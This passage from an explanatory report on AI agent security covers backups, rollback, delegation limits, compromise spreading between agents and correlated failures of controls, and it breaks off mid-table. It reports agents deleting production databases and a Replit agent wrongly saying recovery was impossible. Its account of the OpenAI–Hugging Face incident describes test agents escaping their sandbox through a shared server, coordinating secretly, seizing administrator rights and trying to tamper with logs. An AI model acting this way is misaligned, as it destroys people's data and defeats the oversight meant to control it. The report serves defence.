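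The snapshots must also be protected from the agent. If the credential that can delete customer records can also delete snapshots, a hijacked or mistaken agent can destroy both. The retailer should keep its backups under a separate account that neither the agent nor its harness can use, in storage that blocks deletions until a set date. The SANS and AWS guidance similarly recommends backups that nobody can alter, kept in storage that the agent's credentials cannot access.

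### Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a change freeze, but the freeze evidently did not remove the agent's access. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in the development environment had deleted production data, which he said "should never be possible".

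Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not recover the deleted data. He tried it anyway, and it worked. On July 18, the same day he posted about the deletion, he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," according to LatestLY. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so staff need recovery instructions that don't depend on the agent's advice. Replit afterwards began separating development and production databases automatically.

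Recovery took longer at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the founder, Crane, describes what happened on April 24, 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential problem while working in the company's test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to delete the production database with one request, in nine seconds.

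Railway's ordinary backups were on the same volume, and Crane reports that they disappeared with it. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old. Rental customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars that had no bookings on record, and Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

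Railway eventually restored all of PocketOS's data, according to the company's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It kept separate "disaster backups" offsite, whether or not a customer had set up any backups of its own. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported the recovery on April 30, so it took between 30 hours and six days. The offsite copy survived because the agent's token could not access it, but Crane couldn't access it either and had to wait for Railway.

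In both accounts, the token could delete the database. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs, and it also delays the deletion of backups.

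This protection doesn't cover data deleted by commands inside the database. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway to recover business data lost through such a command. The post doesn't say whether an agent ran it. A reply explained that the volume was intact, so the safeguards that saved PocketOS didn't apply, and that Railway could not reverse individual database commands. An operator therefore needs a way to recover from deletions made through each route an agent has, including commands to the database itself.

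### Allow, record and undo

An operator who can reliably undo an action may not need to prevent it. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, called this approach optimistic access control. Zurko (1999), in *New Security Paradigms Workshop (NSPW '99)*, reports that Povey's example at a workshop that year was a hospital cut off by a storm, where a patient will die unless the night staff can open information they normally can't.

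Povey divided actions into legitimate, questionable and dangerous. The system allows legitimate actions and blocks dangerous ones as usual. It also allows questionable actions, but records them so that an administrator can reverse any that turn out to be wrong. This requires several conditions:

- Every permitted action has a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state.
- The system identifies each user and records enough in an append-only log to reconstruct and reverse the action.
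- Users generally behave well, and rarely need to do anything questionable.
- An administrator can repair the damage.

Povey's prototype, tudo, copied files before a user changed them, so that an administrator could restore them later. He thought the approach suited collaborative, urgent work such as health care, but judged that the risk of fraud outweighed the benefits in financial systems.

Suppose the support agent adds 200 notes a day to order records. At a minute each, approving them would take 200 minutes. If 1% are wrong and each takes ten minutes to correct, allowing them all and fixing the wrong ones later would take 20 minutes (these numbers are invented too). Approval would take less time only if more than 10% were wrong. But the saving depends on finding the two wrong notes without reading the whole log, for example through complaints, because reading all 200 entries could take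 as long as approving them.

The assumption about good behaviour is the hardest to meet. Povey expected administrators to correct or punish users who abused the system, but that would not deter a hijacked agent. Zurko reports that the workshop debated whether the idea could work with hostile programs. An agent can take many more questionable actions in an hour than a person can, so the retailer would still need to limit how many it can take.

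Undoing an action may also fail to undo what happened while it was in effect. Povey's example was a user who briefly loosens the permissions on an important file. An administrator can restore the permissions but can't be sure what the user did in the meantime. Similarly, staff could reverse a change to a customer's email address, but the support agent might already have written to the new one. Optimistic control suits order notes much better than addresses or refunds, because order notes affect little else.

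### Research systems that give agents an undo

Many recent systems combine undo with staging. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent's changes to local files in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which data each result came from. When the task is ready to finish, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

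Cordon can catch leaks in which each call is permitted on its own, such as reading a log that contains a secret key and then posting a summary of it in a company chat. On 45 risky tasks, an ordinary agent broke the policy every time. The researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45.

These figures are mainly evidence that staging prevents harm. Chen and colleagues tested undo itself in five scripted cases. The median rollback time was about four milliseconds, and all 15 checks that the agent could resume its work succeeded. But rollback covers only local changes. Once Cordon has sent a message, it can record what happened and support compensating actions, but it can't take the message back.

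Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (2026) works out the steps for reversing it, so that a person can inspect those steps before approving the action. This could help the retailer tell an action that is easy to reverse from one that only appears to be.

There is little evidence on how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offered any rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

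Hapuarachchi's November 2026 study looked for public reports from real use of 38 coding agents and other agent platforms, along with 12 research systems. It defined recovery mechanisms broadly, including approvals and logs. Of 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other ten were unclear. Resuming from a saved state fully succeeded in one of 27 reports, and rollback in one of 15. When one user of the coding agent Aider reversed a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they helped people find and repair the problem.

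These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports came only from public pages where users describe problems, and someone whose rollback worked has little reason to post. AI models also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Whatever the true rates, none of the 38 products offered compensation for an agent's outside actions, and Hapuarachchi found no public report that anyone had used a research system's recovery guarantees in real operation. A retailer that wants to reverse refunds or courier bookings will probably have to build the procedure itself.

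### Effects that no undo reaches

For some effects, no procedure can restore the earlier situation. They make up much of the irreversible term D in the loss model.

| Effect | What the retailer can do afterwards | What would have helped beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger receives a customer's address | Warn the customer | Limit which records the agent can read |
| A customer receives a reply with a fraudulent link | Send a correction, which she may read too late | Hold replies that contain links |
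| A dishonest customer receives a refund | Ask for the money back | Delay the payment |

Payments are a partial exception because money is replaceable. A bank or an honest recipient may return a mistaken payment, but a stranger who was paid on a false claim has probably withdrawn the money and may be impossible to find.

Staging can help with payments and messages if the retailer holds them before they are sent. If the payment system held each day's refunds until the next morning, staff could cancel up to $2,000 of false refunds before any money was lost. Honest customers would wait an extra day, though the retailer could shorten the delay for those with a long purchase history.

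## Limiting how far a failure spreads between agents

Splitting the support agent into one agent that reads emails and another that issues refunds keeps strangers' text away from the payment tool. But the email agent still has to send instructions to the refund agent, so if the email agent is compromised, it can try to misuse the refund agent through those messages. Larger systems have many such connections. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from the user through the operator and the main agent to sub-agents and then tools, and note that each sub-agent may have its own hidden instructions, memory and credentials.

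### How much authority an agent can pass on

An agent that delegates a subtask should pass on only permissions that it holds itself and that the subtask needs. If H is the set of permissions the delegating agent holds and N is the set the subtask needs, the delegated set D satisfies

D ⊆ H ∩ N

Suppose the retailer puts a coordinating agent in charge of the other two (another invention), with these permissions:

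H = {read email, look up order, refund, reply}

The reader needs only {read email}, so it gets nothing else. The retailer's list for the refund agent is too generous, because the finance department uses the same agent:

N = {look up order, refund, pay supplier}

H ∩ N = {look up order, refund}

The refund agent therefore can't pay a supplier while it works for the coordinator. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also describes conditional delegation, which the retailer could use to make the refund permission valid only while the customer's email is open.

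*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies the intersection at every step of a chain, so lengthening the chain can never increase its authority. Software outside the agents computes the intersection, so a hijacked agent cannot enlarge its own grant. In *Agent-ZTA* (2026), an agent's authority depends on the path by which a request reached it. The refund agent could pay suppliers on behalf of the finance department but not on behalf of the support team, a separation that Hardy's compiler lacked. The intersection is only an upper limit, and the system can reduce an agent's authority further after a security alarm.

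Limits on amounts need their own rule. If the coordinator starts ten refund agents and each inherits the $2,000 daily limit, together they could pay out $20,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires the sub-agents' budgets to total no more than the parent agent's remaining budget. The software must also update the balance in a single step, so that two agents can't spend the same money.

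*DelegateGuard* (2026) extends the rule to the purpose of the work, the data, the destinations and the number of further delegations. In its example, an agent that summarises confidential contracts may create a formatting agent that can transform text and send it to the user. If the summarising agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the formatting agent's model proposes anything.

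*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges that a ceiling on a sub-agent's access limits what the sub-agent can obtain for itself, but not what it can learn from its parent. If the coordinator pastes the customer's whole email into the refund agent's task, the refund agent reads it even though it never had permission to read email.

### The procurement scenario

In May 2026 six national cyber agencies, from Australia, the United States (two agencies), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* includes a hypothetical case in which trust between agents makes a small compromise much worse:

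1. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment.
2. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and thereby gains the use of the agent's excessive privileges.
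4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

The organisation needed to narrow the agent's permissions so that a tool with a minor job could never lead to a payment. Rechecking the existing permissions before each payment would not have been enough, because they allowed the payments. The organisation also needed logs that recorded which tool's output had prompted each approval.

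A second hypothetical case in the guidance is closer to the retailer's. An attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to an agent that sorts support tickets, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The ticket-sorting agent relies on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request, and it is not adequately separated from its neighbours.

The agencies recommend separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with delegations that expire. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Approving payments is hardly such a task, and a strict reading would probably exclude $500 refunds too.

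### How SEAgent stops a confused deputy

A search agent installed from an unverified source could ask a household's smart-lock agent to open the front door. A check of the lock agent's identity and permissions would let the request through, because the lock agent is genuine and has permission to open the door. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this failure, in which the lock agent becomes a confused deputy. The paper's defence, SEAgent, checks where the request came from.

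SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy governs access and an agent cannot hand out exceptions. It works as follows:

1. Before the system runs, someone labels each agent as trusted or unverified. Each tool gets labels for what it acts on, what it does and how sensitive the action is.
2. During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved. Each message or tool result adds an arrow from its source to its recipient.
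3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the paths leading to it with its policies. One policy forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.
4. SEAgent finds the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door, and blocks the call.

This check is deterministic once the labels are set. But the labels stay fixed while the system runs, and a wrong label can leave a gap in the protection. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the action, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A policy can also have SEAgent ask the user instead of blocking the action, and a user who chooses "always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception.

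The evidence for multi-agent protection is limited to the door example and similar case studies. Ji and colleagues also ran a multi-agent benchmark, but with the policies switched off, so it doesn't measure how often the policies would block legitimate cooperation. They might do so constantly at the retailer, because another of SEAgent's standard policies stops unverified outside content from leading to a sensitive change, and every honest refund starts with an email from a stranger. The retailer would need a narrow exception for refunds that pass its other rules.

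### When a summary gets more trust than its source

Anthropic describes a trade-off in using sub-agents. A sub-agent can read untrusted material and return only structured facts, which shields the main agent from the raw text. But if the main agent trusts those facts more than an ordinary tool result because they came from its own sub-agent, an attacker who influences the sub-agent gains that extra trust.

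Suppose a customer writes that a manager has promised her $480. The refund agent might doubt this claim if it read the email itself, but the reader agent's summary could turn it into "refund of $480 approved by manager", which looks like the retailer's own record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise that an earlier agent's output is not proof of authorisation, and that the system should authorise each privileged action afresh. Here, the refund agent should look for the manager's approval in the order system.

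In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents continue someone else's harmful work. They gave agents 20 tasks, either from a clean start or with a prohibited action already under way. In four model configurations, agents caused harm in 0–5% of tasks from a clean start and in 40–95% after inheriting the unsafe work. They also caused harm more often after inheriting unsafe work than when asked directly for the same harm, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

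With 20 tasks, 5% is one failure, so the lower figures are imprecise. The researchers also used a modified model to write the unsafe work and inserted it as the agent's own history, which may be more persuasive than a message from another agent. Still, the large gap suggests that testing agents one at a time, from a clean start, can greatly underestimate the risk.

One remedy is to keep each claim labelled with its source. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such labels eliminated the unauthorised actions that occurred when merged memories lost their sources. With these labels, as in FIDES, one untrusted email can make a whole summary untrusted. The harness can avoid this by summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

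### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe an infection by the average number of new cases that each case causes. For agents, a simple version is

R = contacts × chance of passing the compromise on

A contact is another agent that acts on a compromised agent's output before anyone stops it. If each compromised agent has five contacts and a 30% chance of compromising each one, it compromises 1.5 others on average (R = 1.5), and the number of compromised agents grows. After four rounds of hand-offs, the average total is about 13, including the first agent. With two contacts and the same 30% chance, R is 0.6, and the spread dies out after compromising an average of 2.5 agents, including the first.

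The model assumes that all agents are equally exposed and equally vulnerable, that each hand-off succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that there are always new agents to reach. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that such a model describes only the early phase of spread. The assumption of independence is doubtful even in that phase, because text that deceives one agent will probably deceive another that runs the same underlying model.

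The same paper shows why shared message boards are dangerous. If every agent reads every post, each agent is in contact with all the others, and a tenfold rise in contacts cancels out a tenfold improvement in resistance. On the paper's figures, R would pass the threshold of 1 in a group of more than ten agents, even with the most resistant model in the paper.

An average can also hide a loop between two kinds of agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) handles this with four numbers. At the retailer, let a compromised reader compromise an average of a other readers and b refund agents, and let a compromised refund agent compromise c readers and d other refund agents. Even if a and d are both below 1, the compromise grows when

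bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Suppose a and d are 0.2, b is 2 and c is 0.4. Then bc is 0.8 and the right-hand side is 0.64, so the compromise grows, even though each refund agent passes it to only 0.6 agents on average. If refund agents could not send anything back to readers, c would be zero and the spread would die out.

Failures can spread this way without an attacker. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies the same threshold to false claims that agents invent and repeat to one another.

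### What experiments have measured

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested how hostile instructions spread among simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not contact each other. The assistants' users exchanged files, and the researchers put the instructions in one file at the start. In 36 groups of three to 12 assistants, the instructions reached an average of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The averages for two other models were in between.

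In larger groups of 30, each assistant compromised early on passed the instructions to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. This average later fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. Of the compromised assistants, 53% passed the instructions to nobody, while the 20% that spread them most caused 69% of the transmissions.

An assistant that read a contaminated file adopted the hostile goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the files that unaffected assistants read were contaminated. Low exposure therefore limited the spread more than resistance did, which is a reason to reduce the number of contacts first.

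These rates are probably higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve against a well-defended system. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 development runs for GPT-5.6 Luna. The harness also did not screen what assistants stored in memory or restrict their connections to public websites. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no impact observed outside simulated tool calls.

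### What separation costs

**Separate memory** stops agents from writing directly into each other's memory, but they then repeat each other's lookups and may lose context at a hand-off. SEAgent clears each agent's context after every round and restores only relevant entries with their origins attached. In its tests, simulated users then had to send up to 20% more requests per task. Private memory alone is not enough, since compromise still spread among the simulated assistants that had it. Resetting a compromised assistant doesn't end an outbreak either, because the assistant may read another contaminated file. One such file kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps. Responders should therefore quarantine shared files as well, starting with the most widely read.

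**Restricted channels** limit who can send what to whom. The retailer could let the reader send the refund agent only an order number and one of ten complaint types. This leaves little room for a hostile instruction, but the reader also couldn't pass on that a customer returned her mixer late because she was in hospital, so a member of staff would have to handle her case. Wu, Ying and colleagues cite earlier research in which defences that reduced spread also impaired collaboration.

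The restriction must also cover unintended routes. In the Hugging Face incident, agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Wu, Ying and colleagues examined public systems for testing agents and found one whose default settings let supposedly separate containers exchange data over a shared network. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network blocked the exchange, but programs inside it still ran.

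**Rate limits** reduce the number of contacts a failing agent can make before someone stops it. If an agent hands work to 20 others an hour and staff take 15 minutes to react, it makes five contacts. A limit of eight an hour reduces that to two. If each contact has a 30% chance of spreading the failure, R falls from 1.5 to 0.6. However, the limit delays legitimate work whenever an agent has more than eight hand-offs to make in an hour. Reacting within six minutes would also reduce the contacts to two, without this delay. Rate limits also help in the agencies' hypothetical case of agents that keep replanning and passing tasks around until the system runs short of resources.

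**Circuit breakers** can cut the connection between two agents as well as suspend a single agent's tools. If the payment system rejects five requests from one reader within an hour (an invented threshold), the harness could stop delivering that reader's messages and send its emails to staff, while other readers would carry on. A false alarm wastes staff time, and a breaker on an agent that many others depend on can halt them all.

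Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can outlive the supervisor that started them, so cutting off one agent may leave its sub-agents running. The breaker should also cancel every permission the agent has passed on. Cancellation may not take effect at once, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants and live checks for high-risk permissions.

All these controls are easiest to apply when one organisation runs every agent. If the retailer's agents deal with a courier company's agent, the retailer can restrict the messages its own agents accept and cut the connection, but it can't clear the other agent's memory or find out what else that agent has contacted.

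## Testing whether the layers fail independently

The case for using several controls rests on multiplying their miss rates. If three controls each miss 10% of harmful actions and fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same action is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so three mediocre controls are together as effective as one very good one.

Multiplying the controls' failure rates gives the wrong answer if the controls tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail at once in one in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, all ten fail in 10% of cases, and nine of them add no protection.

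### Common-cause failure

Most sets of controls fall somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several controls at once. Let p be each control's miss rate, and let β be the fraction of its misses that come from a cause it shares with the others. In a simple version of what reliability engineers call the beta-factor model, the chance that three controls all miss is

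P = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

βp is the chance that the shared cause defeats all three controls, and ((1 − β)p)³ is the chance that three separate faults coincide. With p = 10% and β = 0.2, these are 2% and about 0.05%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 2%, roughly twenty times the rate for independent controls. If the invented support agent receives four hostile emails a day, as assumed earlier, about 30 a year would get past all three controls, compared with one or two if the controls were independent.

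Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared cause, which affects which improvements are worth making.

| Controls | Chance that all of them miss |
| --- | --- |
| Three, with β = 0.2 | 2.05% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same shared weakness | 2.00% |
| The same three, plus a fourth without that weakness | 0.2% |
| Three with half the miss rate, and β still 0.2 | 1.0% |
| Three with the original miss rate, and β = 0.1 | 1.1% |

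Both candidates for the fourth control miss 10% of harmful actions on their own, but here one adds almost no protection, while the other cuts the risk to a tenth.

Nobody knows β in advance. An estimate from ordinary tests will probably be too low for an attacker who makes repeated attempts and looks for weaknesses that the controls share. The model also treats all harmful actions alike, which suits a classifier better than a deterministic rule. The retailer's $500 ceiling misses every false claim below $500 and none above it. For a rule like this, it is more useful to ask which harmful actions it lets through and whether another control would stop them.

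### What controls can have in common

| Shared element | How it could defeat several of the retailer's controls |
| --- | --- |
| One model | The agent and the classifier that checks its refunds run on the same model, so an email that persuades one may persuade the other |
| One credential | The key that issues refunds can also raise the daily limit |
| One network service | Order lookups and alarms pass through the same proxy, so an intruder who controls it can copy records and suppress the alarms |
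| One administrator | One person can raise the ceiling, turn off the card rule and silence the alerts, and so can anyone who steals that person's login |
| One assumption | The harness opens the sender's record and replies to the address on file, assuming that the customer controls her mailbox. If a thief has taken it over, he gets her order details |

A mistaken assumption is probably the hardest of these to find, because every control works as designed and passes its own tests. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, for example, the model's defences all relied on the assumption that an instruction from the user reflected what the user wanted.

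### Correlated errors in language models

Measurements so far suggest that buying the checker from a different company does less to avoid the shared-model problem than a retailer might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

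After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed more often by only about two percentage points in one set and seven in the other. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, two excellent models may fail less independently than two mediocre ones.

Those models are now old, but a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even stronger agreement. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

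A designer needs to know how often a checker fails on the same cases as the agent, which isn't quite the same as how often they agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring this. All 37 models it tested failed the same 160 of some 12,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, even models that were each wrong 80% of the time would have all failed only about three of the same questions. Some of the 160 may have had faulty answer keys, and others may have been very hard, though a hard case that every checker gets wrong is also a common cause of failure.

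Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models' answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

All of these tests used questions with known answers, and none concerned security. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more relevant. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, given their overall rejection rate of 13.6%. Replacing one of the models with a person therefore doesn't guarantee independence either.

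The methods that developers use to make models safe may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals during training. Training on human ratings, on another model's ratings and on labels from a weaker supervisor are three of the cheapest methods, and they share almost all of these conditions. An agent and its checker might therefore fail together if developers trained them in similar ways. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances, even if it fails more often. Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent about whether one method is vulnerable to deception and collusion.

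### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes several barriers that looked separate but depended on the same internal server.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. They could install software from an internal package server running Artifactory. Many of the sandboxes used the same credential for this server, which could connect to the internet to download packages. Once the agents learned to misuse the server, they could reach both the internet and each other.

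| Date | Control | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | Separation between agents | An agent left a message for others on the package server, which became a message board |
| May 26 | Block on internet access | Agents reached the internet through the server |
| June 26 | Access control on the server | Agents gained administrator rights |
| June 27 | Response to an alarm | Staff traced suspicious activity to the test but let it continue |
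| July 5–7 | Repair | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Block on internet access | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face's internal barriers | Agents spread from one program to several groups of servers |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring | An alarm led OpenAI to the agents' activity |

OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27, the monitoring worked and responders identified the test responsible, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On July 5, after heavy use made the server unavailable, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand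 its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them.

OpenAI's repair removed the shared credential from new sandboxes and blocked the flaws responders knew about. But it didn't fix the common cause, which was that the agents could reach a server with internet access. They were back online within about a day of the tests resuming.

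The alarm on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. By then the intrusion into Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already announced it. OpenAI connected the two on July 20.

Even after the alarm, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with detection, so a monitoring tool's secrets should be stored where the systems it watches can't reach them.

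### The safeguards OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure what the models could do. The agents also ran without the system prompts used in OpenAI's products and without auto-review, in which another model examines risky tool calls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the production harness and system prompt can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined.

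The incident is evidence that a company can have many safeguards and still run its most dangerous work with only a few of them. With the model-based protections off, the isolation needed to be stronger than usual. Their absence also makes the incident poor evidence of how often OpenAI's products would behave this way.

One of the safeguards missing from the ExploitGym runs was OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This monitoring could probably have stayed on, since reading the reasoning need not have affected the results.

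OpenAI claims that the monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch something new. An alert would also have helped only if staff had then stopped the test, which they chose not to do on June 27.

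Outside researchers have checked part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the models behaved. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors ultimately see. If so, the separation between the agents and their logs held after several other barriers had failed.

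### Hugging Face's detection and response

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off their access on Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says linking several signals exposed the intrusion.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's later timeline shows that several security layers produced signals, but Hugging Face did not raise their priority or connect them while the attack was developing. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Each layer could detect something, but all of them depended on the same later step to turn weak signals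 into a serious alarm.

Hugging Face's internal barriers also had a common cause of failure. The company kept its servers in separate clusters, but a setup error had given one shared account administrator rights over several of them. When the agents stole that account's credential, they got past the barriers between those clusters all at once.

The damage was still limited. Hugging Face said in a statement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test's challenges and solutions. It found no tampering with its public models or published software. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder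 within minutes on any day of the week.

The investigation unexpectedly depended on outside model providers. Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

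### An ordinary isolation failure

noze, an IT company, argues that the most solid lesson of the incident is not about AI. Its analysis blames three ordinary mistakes at Hugging Face: the account with too many rights, a signing key stored where a compromised program could read it, and a network key left in a place where code ran.

This reading also fits OpenAI's part of the incident. A sandbox is not isolated if it can reach the internet through another server. A credential shared by many users and an alarm that staff investigate but don't act on are also familiar problems. A human attacker could have exploited all these weaknesses.

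The ordinary reading doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. Nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face; they were looking for solutions to their test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that similar probing of infrastructure had increased during one of the main model's training runs, where the probing sometimes earned a reward.

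Both explanations seem right about different parts of the incident. The models' training and the unsolved tasks help explain why the agents started looking for a way out, and ordinary mistakes explain much of how far they got. A retailer can't retrain the model, but it can fix the ordinary mistakes. It has to fix them more thoroughly than before, because about 1,200 agents sharing what they learn can try far more routes than a human tester.

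Much of this evidence comes from the two companies involved, and some details have changed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI updated its description of the incident to report limited use of four accounts on outside services.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. It describes two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, and controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. It also made monitoring of the models' reasoning mandatory for tool-using tests and reinforcement learning runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

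For the most severe alerts from this monitoring, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this might have stopped the test on June 27, when continuing was the default.

Two layers of network isolation should reduce β, but only if they don't depend on the same service, credential or administrator. Testers can check for a shared dependency by making one layer fail and seeing whether the other still works.

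### Testing one layer at a time

OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break their most important security guarantees. Its reasoning is that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. The retailer could follow a simpler procedure for each harmful action it wants to prevent:

1. List the controls that should stop the action, and the services, credentials, people and assumptions that each one depends on.
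2. Assume that the model is hostile. Replace it with a short script that sends the harmful tool call to the harness, so that the test doesn't depend on persuading a real model to misbehave.
3. Turn off one control and send the call. Check in the system where the harm would occur, such as the payment system, that the next control stops it.
4. Restore that control, turn off a different one and test again. Then make each shared element fail, for example by giving the script the harness's credential.
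5. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, tools, permissions or network.

Suppose the retailer tests two harmful refunds and gets these results (all invented). The model counts as failed throughout.

| Attempted refund | Harness rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
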